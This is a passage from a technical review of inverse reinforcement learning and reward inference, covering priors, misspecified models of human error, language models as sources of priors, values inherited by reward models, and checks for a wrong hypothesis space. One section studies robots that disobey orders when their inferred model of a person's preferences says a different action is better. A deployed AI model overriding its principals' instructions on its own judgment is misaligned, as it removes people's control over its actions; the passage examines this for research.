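The choice of allowed rewards matters more for someone designing a prior. Strong log-concavity is impossible if the learner considers every reward function, because potential shaping changes the reward without changing any of the probabilities, so the log-probability is flat in that direction. Hong and colleagues' assumption therefore rules out the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate exploit. In the mailroom example, a learner that only had to infer the bonus for going straight to the exit could not have assigned the mailroom a 90-point penalty.

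A prior could also prevent the mistake without forbidding the second reward. An independent Gaussian prior with $\sigma = 10$ on each of the three rewards makes the true one about $e^{90}$ times as probable as the one with the mailroom charges. Skalse and Abate count a single bad pair of rewards as a failure, however improbable it is. They acknowledge that a smaller set of likely rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but only if it contains the true one. Fixing the overall size of the rewards isn't enough, because a large shaping term can take up nearly all of that size and leave a real preference so weak that a tiny change in behaviour reverses it.

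### Tests with simulated and human players

Hong and colleagues tested less contrived mistakes in the model of the human. In three small gridworlds, the learner had to infer the value of a distant goal, while a nearer stopping point was worth 1. The simulated people underestimated either their chance of slipping or the importance of later rewards. In both cases, small differences between the person's policy and the assumed one led to small errors in the inferred reward.

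They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Here the learner had to infer the position of the pad. The simulated players either misjudged the power of their engines or were still learning the game. (*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for modelling human errors assume a fixed policy, which someone who is still learning doesn't have.)

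For the human test, ten people played a simplified version, and the researchers trained a network to imitate their combined play. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumes they fly skillfully may infer that they were aiming for the spot where they crashed. The researchers gradually mixed the imitation network into the assumed model, and the inferred position became more accurate as the network's share increased.

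This is encouraging, but each test had only one unknown number, so the learner could not explain a mistake with an elaborate alternative reward. The human test also improved the model by adding the right answer to it. Adding a plausible but false theory of human error might not produce the same steady improvement.

### Options the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger one. Since the shopper saw only one packet, the purchase is no evidence about their taste in packaging. Suppose the learner thinks they saw both, and that a shopper who likes flashy packaging picks the flashy packet with probability 0.9 and one who wants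 value for money picks it with probability 0.1. After seeing the purchase, the learner multiplies the odds that the shopper likes flashy packaging by 9.

Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of error in four gridworlds containing lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2 points. The person picked the best path from one list of options, while the learner assumed a different list. They measured regret, the value lost compared with a learner given the right list, and averaged it over 24 cases of each kind.

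| The learner's list | Could the person choose the best path on either list? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so these errors usually made no difference to the robot's behaviour. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. In these cases, the person has only bad paths to choose from and picks the one with slightly less lava. The learner's list of available paths leaves out the one the person rejected and includes shorter, safer ones that the person couldn't take. The chosen path is the worst on this list, so the learner infers that the person prefers lava and longer paths.

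The first two rows cancel out because swapping the two lists turns any loss into an equal gain if the person would pick the same path from either list. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if both versions of the mix-up are equally likely.

Giving the learner a long list of options, as the paper suggests, makes the disasters in the last row less likely. However, a list that is too long causes the peanut mistake, and also the error in the paper's one experiment with a realistic bias. In that experiment, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal. The learner assumed that the person had also rejected a path that avoided the lava altogether, and the regret was 0.666.

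### Assuming less about people

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), the designer specifies only a limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible, rather than a detailed model of human error. The learner keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Each new demonstrator can rule out more rewards. If the demonstrators vary enough, the remaining set can come close to the set of rewards that make the true best policy optimal, even if nobody acted optimally.

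By contrast, the researchers constructed cases in which maximum-entropy IRL and a method based on ranking the demonstrators keep a fixed error, even though the guaranteed error of their own method becomes as small as one likes. Those cases show what can go wrong, not how often it does. The new method also has a weak point, because it needs limits that are really true. A limit that is too strict can exclude the person's actual reward, while a generous one leaves many candidates. A constant reward always survives, so the learner still needs some further preference among rewards. (*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes a different approach and learns the link between behaviour and reward from data.)

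*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a more reassuring bound by combining a restricted set of rewards with demonstrations under several different dynamics. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features, with a limit on the size of the weights. Error is the value the person would lose if a robot acted on the learned reward. If the assumed noise level is wrong, or the person is not quite optimal in some other way, the guarantees still hold, with an extra error proportional to the value the person loses through their own mistakes. The bound is therefore useful for someone who occasionally takes a slightly longer route, but much less useful for someone so short-sighted that they miss most of the available reward.

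## Can a pretrained language model supply the prior?

A pretrained language model can supply much of a prior over goals, which saves designers work and reduces the number of demonstrations a learner needs. But the model brings in values that nobody chose, and tens of thousands of human judgements are sometimes not enough to remove them.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it about what people want. The model can therefore usually fill in unstated preferences, such as that people don't want hot coffee spilled on their laptops or themselves. It might remedy the most common failure of hand-made priors, in which the designer forgets to include something.

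### Marking what matters

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to decide which parts of a situation are relevant, a choice usually made by the person who writes the feature list. In the paper's task, a robot arm delivers a mug of coffee near a table, a laptop and a person. The state is 19 numbers giving the position and rotation of the robot's hand and the positions of everything else.

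Each demonstration comes with an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o receives the instruction and a description of the state, and returns a mask $m$ with a 1 for each number that matters and a 0 for each that doesn't. Here it should keep only the positions of the hand and the laptop. The learner then fits a neural-network reward with maximum-entropy IRL, plus a penalty called the masking loss:

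$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}\mid\ell)-r(s\mid\ell)\,\big|$$

Here $\ell$ is the instruction, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with random noise between 0 and 1 added to its $j$th number. The learner incurs a penalty whenever changing an irrelevant number changes the reward.

If the reward were a weighted sum of the 19 numbers, this penalty would act as a Laplace prior centred on zero for the weights on irrelevant numbers, and as a flat prior on the other weights. This is because the noise averages 0.5, so each state adds half the absolute weight on every irrelevant number to the penalty. Hwang and colleagues also tried setting the irrelevant numbers to zero, which amounts to giving any nonzero weight on them a prior probability of zero. If GPT-4o's mask wrongly marks a number as irrelevant, demonstrations can still overrule the penalty, but they can't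 correct the mistake once the number has been set to zero.

The results fit this analysis. Hwang and colleagues simulated people who could like, dislike or ignore each of five features, which gives 242 possible preferences. A learner that received the instruction only as an extra input needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations as Masked IRL to do equally well. Deleting the irrelevant numbers worked with perfect masks but did poorly with GPT-4o's, especially when there were many demonstrations. On a real robot, choosing paths using Masked IRL with GPT-4o's masks reduced the shortfall from the best available path by 44.8%, compared with choosing them without masks. Perfect masks reduced it by 59.4%.

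GPT-4o's masks were only as good as the instructions:

| Instruction | Share of the numbers it marked that mattered | Share of the numbers that mattered that it marked |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.9% | 100% |
| Vague, such as "Stay away" | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Vague, then clarified by GPT-5 | 70.5% | 88.2% |

To clarify an instruction, GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path and guesses what the person was avoiding. In a test with only six simple preferences, its guesses included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. Clarifying removed many irrelevant numbers from the masks. It may also have removed a few relevant ones, which is the worse mistake, but that difference is within the margin of error.

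### Proposing goals in conversation

A mask can only select from a state that somebody has already described. For a task like buying ingredients for a cake, it is hard to list in advance everything a shopper might care about. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, let a language model build the list during a conversation:

1. The agent asks a question and the user answers.
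2. For each goal on the list, the language model role-plays a person with that goal. The probability it gives to the user's actual words is the likelihood of the goal.
3. The list always includes an "unspecified" goal, for which the model role-plays a person without being told what they want. If this explains the answer best, the model proposes new goals.
4. The agent drops goals that the model judges irrelevant, or that have been the least likely for several rounds.
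5. The agent acts on the most likely goals and continues the conversation.

Suppose the list contains "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles", and the user asks for something refreshing. Neither goal makes that request likely, so the unspecified goal ranks highest and the model might add "I want lemonade" to the list. Like the possibility of a new group in Choi and Kim's Dirichlet process, the unspecified goal lets the learner detect that its list is incomplete. The method ranks goals by likelihood alone, so every goal on the list effectively has the same prior. The model's assumptions about people still affect the ranking through the goals it proposes and the probability it assigns to the user's words under each goal.

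Ma and colleagues tested the agent on shopping and household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user. They compared it with an agent that acted on the conversation without tracking goals. For shopping, the goal-tracking agent got higher scores from language-model raters, but human ratings showed no significant difference. Neither set of ratings showed a significant difference for household tasks. The human comparison was small, with 13 evaluations for shopping and 19 for household tasks.

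A follow-up, *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), suggests that proposing goals is harder than ranking them. Its method repeatedly prompts a language model to judge which of two candidates is more likely, then counts the wins. It was tested on 30 multiple-choice questions, with answers standing in for goals. When the correct answer was among the 20 candidates, the method always picked it. When a language model generated ten candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33.3%. Harder comparisons may explain some of this drop, but a ranking method also can't pick the correct goal if it isn't among the candidates.

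In both studies, language models also propose the goals, play the user and do most of the rating, so their mistakes can go unnoticed. Suppose a shopper's profile mentions only that she is a vegetarian from India, where many vegetarians don't eat eggs. If the model overlooks this, the agent won't suggest an eggless cake, the simulated shopper won't ask for one, and the rater won't object to eggs in the basket. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of such problems would together miss 1%, but if both miss the same problems, they would still miss 10%. In the follow-up, scores from GPT-4.1-mini and from people correlated at 0.99 on some of the shopping tasks and 0.85 on some of the household ones. That is reassuring about the rater, but it doesn't test whether the simulated users behave like real ones.

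### Writing rewards as code

A language model can also write the reward function itself. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, show a model some states from expert demonstrations and some from random behaviour, and ask for Python functions that score the expert states higher. They measure the fitness of each function $r$ by how well it separates the two groups:

$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D_r(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}[\log(1-D_r(s))], \qquad D_r(s)=\frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

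$D_r(s)$ is the estimated probability that a state came from the expert, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent would take the observed action. If $\pi(a\mid s) = 0.25$, a reward of 2 gives $D_r(s) = 0.97$ and a reward of −3 gives $D_r(s) = 0.17$.

An evolutionary search then improves the functions. It picks one, favouring those with high fitness, and gives the language model the function's code along with states that the function scored badly. The model revises the code, and the search keeps the best functions for the next round. In some experiments, an agent also trains on the best reward found so far, and its behaviour is added to the "other" group. This exposes rewards that an agent can exploit without doing what the expert did.

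The table shows success rates on some tasks in BabyAI, a set of simple grid-based puzzles. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) is an older method that trains a neural network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's.

| Task | Trained on the true reward | GRACE, 8 demonstrations per task | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 100% | 35% |
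| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Open the matching door | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Many tasks with one reward | 95% | 92% | 31% |

The saving in demonstrations is impressive, but GRACE had an advantage over GAIL because its functions received an exact grid of objects and colours, whereas GAIL had to learn from images. Both methods also received the information that the last state of each demonstration was a success, which is a large hint about the goal. "Open the matching door" is one of three puzzles that Sapora and colleagues invented so that the language model could not have seen them before. GRACE did much worse than the true reward on that puzzle, so the language model's familiarity with the public puzzles may have helped GRACE on those, though one task is weak evidence.

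GRACE has no explicit prior over programs. Many functions can separate eight demonstrations from random behaviour perfectly, and which of them the search finds depends on what the language model tends to write. This tendency is an advantage over a goal grammar, which almost never produces a sensible program by chance. The method is weaker when the state is a long list of numbers without obvious meaning. In a simulation of a walking humanoid, agents trained on rewards that GRACE generated with GPT-4o scored 5,809, compared with 6,521 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models interpret such large arrays poorly.

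### Building a theory-of-mind model

Theory-of-mind models usually need a researcher to specify the possible goals and beliefs and the rules of the environment. In two 2025 papers, a language model specifies these instead, and ordinary software calculates the probabilities.

In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) ask a language model for 20 hypotheses about what a person likes. At each step, the model estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis, and Bayes' rule then gives the posterior.

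Their main test resembles the walk to the closed café. A person passes an open Chinese restaurant, walks to where they can see a Japanese one, finds it closed and goes back to the Chinese one. The best explanation is that they like Japanese food most and Chinese second. Starting from equal priors, the combined method gave this hypothesis a 48.4% probability. GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked directly and 11.9% when asked to carry out the same steps in a single answer. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person still went back to the Chinese one, the combined method gave the hypothesis only 0.3%.

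The combined method also answered 67.5% of questions correctly in a test about people looking for things in a flat, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for humans. It scored lower than an earlier hybrid method on two of the four types of question (46.6% against 68.0%, and 64.3% against 70.7%).

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model to write the environment's rules as well. Gemini 2.0 Flash turns a written description and a series of pictures into a formal model of the actions, the objects and what the person can see. An inverse planner then infers the person's goals and beliefs. The table shows correlations with people's judgements about the student looking for a food truck.

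| Method | His beliefs | His desires |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini answers directly | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Gemini writes the model and then answers | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI's o3 answers directly | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Gemini writes the model and a planner answers | 0.80 | 0.75 |

On nearly the same scenes, the hand-built model of Baker and colleagues reached 0.78 for beliefs and 0.91 for desires. Automating the design didn't lower the score for beliefs, but it lowered the score for desires quite a lot. The second row shows that writing a good model wasn't enough, because Gemini couldn't work out its consequences. Language models have improved a great deal since these experiments, so the advantage over direct answers may now be smaller. The planner also needed a lot of help. The instructions listed every possible action and the size of the grid, and the program read each picture one square at a time.

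In this work, the language model mainly supplies the hypothesis space. Ying and colleagues give every goal and reward on the list equal prior probability, as Gelpí and colleagues do in their main results. *AutoToM* (2025) also lets the structure vary, using a language model to propose which mental states to include and to revise that choice if the results are unsatisfactory.

### Values inherited from pretraining

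The strongest evidence that a language model's assumptions persist comes from reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training. Developers usually start with a pretrained language model and train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, assuming that

$$P(\text{person prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and $\beta = 1$, so reward modelling is closely related to IRL. They are still different problems, and Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, list them separately because they use different data. IRL learns from what people do, so it needs assumptions about how they plan and what else they could have done. In a comparison, the learner knows both options and the person only has to judge them, so the options can include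 responses that the person would never write. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses the term IRL for methods that learn a reward and a policy together from demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons, like demonstrations, leave the reward partly undetermined, so a learner's starting point can matter with comparisons too.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. The researchers asked each model 54 versions of questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how it ranked words from a psychological dictionary as answers. Some of the words relate to agency, such as "success" and "capability", and others to communion, such as "love" and "friends".

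Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The order reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Even for Llama-based models, the ten highest-scoring words included more communion words than agency words on average (3.67 against 2.33). For Gemma-based models, the averages were 5 and 0.

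Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models give to these words, even before any training to follow instructions. They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. In theory, training a model $\pi_1$ on a reward $r$, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point, produces a model $\pi_2$ with probabilities proportional to $\pi_1 e^{\beta r}$. Rearranging gives the reward that would turn one into the other:

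$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer and $c(x)$ doesn't depend on the answer. This is a simple form of IRL with a language model as the demonstrator. After giving less weight to words that neither model would use, Christian and colleagues found that the reward for turning a small Gemma into a small Llama was highest for "Freedom". It was lowest for "Love", apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models.

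The ten reward models had different developers and training data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both on the same comparisons with the same settings. They later repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B. The last row of the table describes models that other researchers had trained.

| Starting models | Number of comparisons | Gap in preference for agency or communion |
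|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000, 27,000 or 53,000 | Tended to shrink with more data |
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000, from a different dataset | Narrowed early in training, then stayed open |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely gone |
| Qwen against Llama | 77,000 | Did not narrow |
| Qwen against Llama | 106,000 | Still open |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by others | More than 630,000 | Still large |

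In the run with 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing after roughly 50,000, about a third of the way through training. The remaining comparisons and a second pass through the dataset didn't close it. A likely reason is that most comparisons contain little evidence about whether love is better than freedom, so the models' preferences on that point stay close to what they were after pretraining.

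These experiments don't show how much data would generally be enough. Other researchers trained the models that saw more than 630,000 comparisons, using a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may have preserved its values too. In their own runs, Christian and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights, which may also have helped the original values persist. They measured mainly one-word answers on two dimensions of value, so other inherited preferences could be weaker or stronger.

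### A prior that nobody wrote down

A designer can write a Gaussian prior on one line and debate its mean with a colleague. But when one reward model gives freedom more weight than another, nobody wrote that difference down. A developer who picks Llama over Gemma because it is cheaper or scores better on a benchmark is also choosing between the models' values, probably without knowing it.

The risk depends on what the language model supplies. People can read a mask, a list of goals or a reward program before a robot acts on it, and demonstrations can correct a mask that works as a penalty. The starting weights of a reward model are much harder to inspect. So using a language model to suggest hypotheses seems safer than using it to initialize the reward without examining the result, provided that something other than that model checks the suggestions.

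Reading a list of suggestions still doesn't show what is missing from it, especially if the reader shares the model's background. Gelpí and colleagues warn that language models may propose stereotyped hypotheses about people, which inference could then reinforce. How much this matters across cultures is unknown, because most of the people in these experiments were simulated and none compared real users from different cultures.

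## How can a learner detect that its prior is wrong?

A learner can sometimes detect a wrong prior by checking how well its hypotheses predict what people do, especially in new situations. The posterior alone can't reveal the problem, because it only compares the hypotheses with each other. Rawat and Rust say features inevitably miss some of what an expert cares about, so a check is nearly always worth having. But a wrong goal can fit the behaviour well, and some errors can't be detected from behaviour at all.

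### Why the posterior gives no warning

Suppose the learner in the coffee example still considers only "protect the laptop", "keep away from my body" and "take the shortest way". A cat is asleep on the table, and the person carries the cup on a long loop around the cat. This path has probability 0.0006 under the laptop goal and 0.0001 under each of the other two.

With equal priors, the posterior is 0.75 for the laptop and 0.125 for each alternative. A second such path raises the laptop's probability to 0.95. After ten, the odds favour the laptop over each alternative by 60 million to 1, so the learner is almost certain of a goal that explains the behaviour very badly.

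This happens because Bayes' rule divides by $P(D)$, the average probability of the data under the prior, so making every likelihood a thousand times smaller leaves the posterior unchanged. $P(D)$ does fall, from 0.43 for the ordinary path in the original example to less than 0.0003 here. But a low $P(D)$ isn't a reliable warning unless the learner has something to compare it with, since any exact path is improbable when thousands are possible.

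### Beta as a warning signal

Bobu and colleagues in effect compare each goal with random behaviour. Instead of fixing $\beta$ in advance, they infer it together with the feature weights $w$. If $b(w,\beta)$ is the learner's current joint probability, and the person demonstrates a path $\zeta$ with feature totals $f_\zeta$, the update is

$$b'(w,\beta) = \frac{P(\zeta\mid w,\beta)\,b(w,\beta)}{\sum_{w',\beta'}P(\zeta\mid w',\beta')\,b(w',\beta')}$$

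Here $P(\zeta\mid w,\beta)$ is the Boltzmann formula for whole paths, with a total reward of $w\cdot f_\zeta$.

Suppose only three paths are possible, and they earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2 under a particular goal. The table shows the probability of each path for three values of $\beta$.

| Path the person takes | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
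| Reward 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Reward 0 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

If the person takes the best path for this goal, a high $\beta$ fits best. If they take either of the others, the goal predicts their behaviour no better than random choice does, so the best value of $\beta$ is zero. The robot raises a warning if

$$\arg\max_\beta\, b'(\beta\mid w) < \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } w$$

In other words, the most probable $\beta$ is below the threshold $\varepsilon$ whichever goal the robot assumes. This suggests that the hypothesis space is missing something, whereas a low $\beta$ under just one goal would suggest only that the person doesn't have that goal.

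The threshold is also why Bobu and colleagues give every weight vector a length of 1. Otherwise, multiplying the weights by ten could push $\beta$ below $\varepsilon$ without changing any prediction. They suggest setting $\varepsilon$ by trying the method on a few simulated paths.

After a warning, the robot can stop and ask what the person wants, or ignore the demonstration and carry on as before. Even without a threshold, the joint update limits the demonstration's effect, because the posterior over goals stays close to the prior if most of the probability is on values of $\beta$ near zero.

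### Twelve people and a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues tested this on demonstrations from the 12 people who guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The robot started with a uniform prior over 19 weightings of its three features (efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop) and nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What it inferred |
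|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | The right weights with a high $\beta$, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | A low $\beta$ under every weighting |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | "Avoid the laptop" with a high $\beta$, from some demonstrations |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

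In the first case, the other two demonstrations came too close to the laptop. In the second case, which the method was designed for, the robot correctly gave no goal a high probability.

The third case is a false match. From the new starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also stayed away from the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred the wrong goal from them. This is the correlated missing feature from the earlier calculation, but in real demonstrations. Other people took the shortest path that avoided their body and ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations gave a low $\beta$. When the robot combined all 12, it was less confident than when it had the feature, but avoiding the laptop still came out slightly ahead.

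The last case shows how a robot can have the right feature and still be unsure. Its feature summed the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the ideal demonstration pushed the cup straight down and then moved it sideways. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looked like a poor attempt to keep that sum low.

### Learning from a push

People can also correct a robot by pushing its arm as it moves. Bobu and colleagues estimate $\beta$ for a push by comparing it with the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount:

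$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\big)}$$

Here $u$ is the actual push, $u^*$ is the gentlest one, $k$ is the number of dimensions in a push, and $\lambda$ measures how much people mind the effort. Suppose the robot knows about the cup's height but not its angle, and the person twists the robot's wrist to hold the cup upright. The twist happens to lower the arm a little. With $k = 7$ and $\lambda = 1$, if the twist has a squared size of 10 and a direct downward push would have needed only 3, the estimate is 0.5. If the person had pushed almost straight down, with a squared size of 4, the estimate would have been 3.5.

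Another 12 people made single corrections to the cup's height, its angle or its distance from their body. The estimates were significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature than when it didn't ($F(1,521) = 9.91$, $p = 0.0017$). This is good evidence of an average difference, but it doesn't show that the robot can classify a single correction reliably, because the estimates varied widely for features it had.

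In a later user study, 12 people pushed a robot to correct it, and the robot updated its weights during the task. The robot carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle, and it either had or lacked the relevant feature. One version learned fully from every push, while a selective version learned less when $\hat\beta$ was low.

When the robot lacked the feature, the selective version's behaviour was significantly closer to the intended behaviour ($p = 0.001$), and its weights changed less ($p = 0.0025$). When the robot had the feature, the two versions did not differ significantly on either measure. People also reported less unintended learning with the selective version ($p = 0.0046$), but did not report that it completed the task better or understood them better.

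We should expect roughly this result, because a selective robot avoids learning something false but still doesn't know what the person wants. The robot also had help from the researchers, who used pushes from the earlier experiment to teach it which values of $\hat\beta$ to trust. They could do this because they had told people in that experiment what to correct. They have no automatic way to do this calibration.

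### What a low beta can't tell us

Bobu and colleagues think the biggest limitation is that a wrong hypothesis space can still explain the behaviour fairly well. This is more likely when the space is large. If the learner has a separate feature for every position on the table, some weighting will make nearly any single path look excellent, including the loop around the cat. The remedy is to collect many varied demonstrations, so that each wrong goal eventually fails to explain one of them. A more flexible hypothesis space therefore needs more data before $\beta$ can reveal that something is missing.

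The method also can't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how the person acts. Someone who plans only a few steps ahead, or who has trouble controlling the heavy arm, will also produce a low $\beta$ under every goal. A designer who responds by adding features may give the learner new ways to misinterpret mistakes as preferences.

### Asking about a feature and teaching a new one

If the feature is on the learner's list but the person gave it little attention, asking the person may be enough. Merker and colleagues look at how much each feature varies between demonstrations. People who care about the distance from the laptop, and attend to it, will keep that distance fairly constant. The learner compares the observed variance with the variance in demonstrations simulated with and without optimising that feature. It then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations,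 which separates people who don't care about the laptop from people who were busy with something else.

In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, on a scale where the range of possible rewards is 1. Extra demonstrations without an explanation made it worse by 0.018, and showing people what the robot had learned so far made it worse by 0.016. The differences are statistically significant but small. The robot always named the right feature, so the study tested whether asking about a feature helps, not whether the robot can detect which feature to ask about. The robot can also ask only about features on its list.

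Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, deal with that case by having the person teach the robot a new feature:

1. The person pushes the arm, and the robot estimates $\beta$. If it is above the threshold, the robot updates its weights as usual.
2. If $\beta$ is too low, the robot asks for several "feature traces". To teach distance from the laptop, the person starts with the arm directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable.
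3. A neural network learns a feature $\phi$ between 0 and 1 that falls along each trace. The network treats each pair of states as a comparison, in which state $s$ has the higher value than $s'$ with probability $e^{\phi(s)}/(e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')})$. It also learns that all traces start at similar values and end at similar values.
4. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then uses the original push to adjust that weight.

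A trace contains much more information about the feature than one would expect from its length. The traces in the main experiments averaged 39 states, which gives 741 ordered pairs. By contrast, an ordinary demonstration shows only which whole path the person prefers, so the learner has to work out both what matters and how much at the same time.

The researchers compared this method with maximum-entropy IRL using a neural network, on three tasks with one feature missing from each. Their method learned a reward closer to the true one for every amount of data they tried. With ten traces or ten demonstrations, it also led to better behaviour. The traces came from an expert who knew how the algorithm worked, but 12 other people then taught features in a simulator. The features these people taught were much closer in quality to an expert's than to random ones, and still produced better rewards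 than IRL did from expert demonstrations on the real robot.

These people all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone who is vaguely uncomfortable with a robot's movements may not know where "comfort" is high or low. Accidental correlations also caused problems when the network received both positions and orientations, so the researchers gave it only one or the other, which is a strong hint about what the feature might be.

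### Orders that the robot would refuse

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proposes a warning signal for robots that receive orders. The robot in the paper infers a person's feature weights from the orders so far, then does whatever is best under those weights, even if this means disobeying. If people sometimes give bad orders and the robot's model is right, this can work better than always obeying. But a robot whose model is missing features disobeys more than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys.

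The check is whether the robot obeys its first order. A robot that chooses the weights that make the order most probable will obey if some weights make the ordered action the best one available. If it refuses, no weights on the features it knows can explain the order. Suppose three routes score −1, 0 and 1 on both of the features a robot knows. No weights make the middle route better than both of the others, so a person who orders it probably cares about something other than those two features, or has made a mistake.

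In Milli and colleagues' test, the robot obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had received. If it would have refused more than a small share of them, it keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own estimate of what the person wants. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't.

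The check probably fails to detect when only a few features are missing. The simulations had ten actions with random features, and the person cared about ten features. A robot that models only one feature can explain only orders to take the action with the highest or lowest value of that feature, which are two of the ten possible orders. But a robot that models nine features can find weights that make any of the ten actions best, so it would never refuse a first order or detect that the tenth feature is missing.

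The method also works only for a robot that ignores its prior. A robot that uses its prior might refuse its first order because the prior outweighs the order, and Milli and colleagues know of no equally simple test for that case.

### Four statistical checks

Statisticians have general ways to check a model, and these apply to IRL too. They detect different faults.

**Predicting new situations.** The designer sets aside some demonstrations, fits the model to the rest and measures the probability it assigns to the ones set aside. Suppose the learner's list omits the body goal, and the learner has inferred "protect the laptop". If the demonstrations set aside come from the same table, the model gives each one a probability of 0.6 and nothing looks wrong. If they come from a table with the laptop at the far end, the probability drops to 0.1. The check can catch a missing feature or a false correlation,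 but only if the designer sets aside whole situations instead of random demonstrations.

Testing how well a learner predicts individual actions can also reveal overconfidence that doesn't show in its performance. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces QVIRL, a method that approximates the posterior over rewards quickly enough to use on video games. In Pong, QVIRL scored 19.7, compared with 20.0 and 19.1 for two methods that don't represent uncertainty about the reward. But those two methods gave some of the expert's actions in new demonstrations a tiny probability, so the average log-likelihood of the expert's actions was −12.4 and −14.8 for them, compared with −2.1 for QVIRL.

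**Simulating behaviour.** The designer draws rewards from the posterior, simulates a set of demonstrations with each one and compares these sets with the real demonstrations. If people keep the cup 45 centimetres from their body on average, and only 4 of 1,000 simulated sets have an average that large, the model is missing something. The designer can measure this distance even if the reward doesn't include it, provided the data include the person's position.

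This check can also give clues about the human model. Boltzmann-rational mistakes should scatter in all directions, so if everyone errs in the same direction, a planning error or a physical difficulty is a plausible cause. The check is lenient, though, because the model has already been fitted to the data it has to reproduce.

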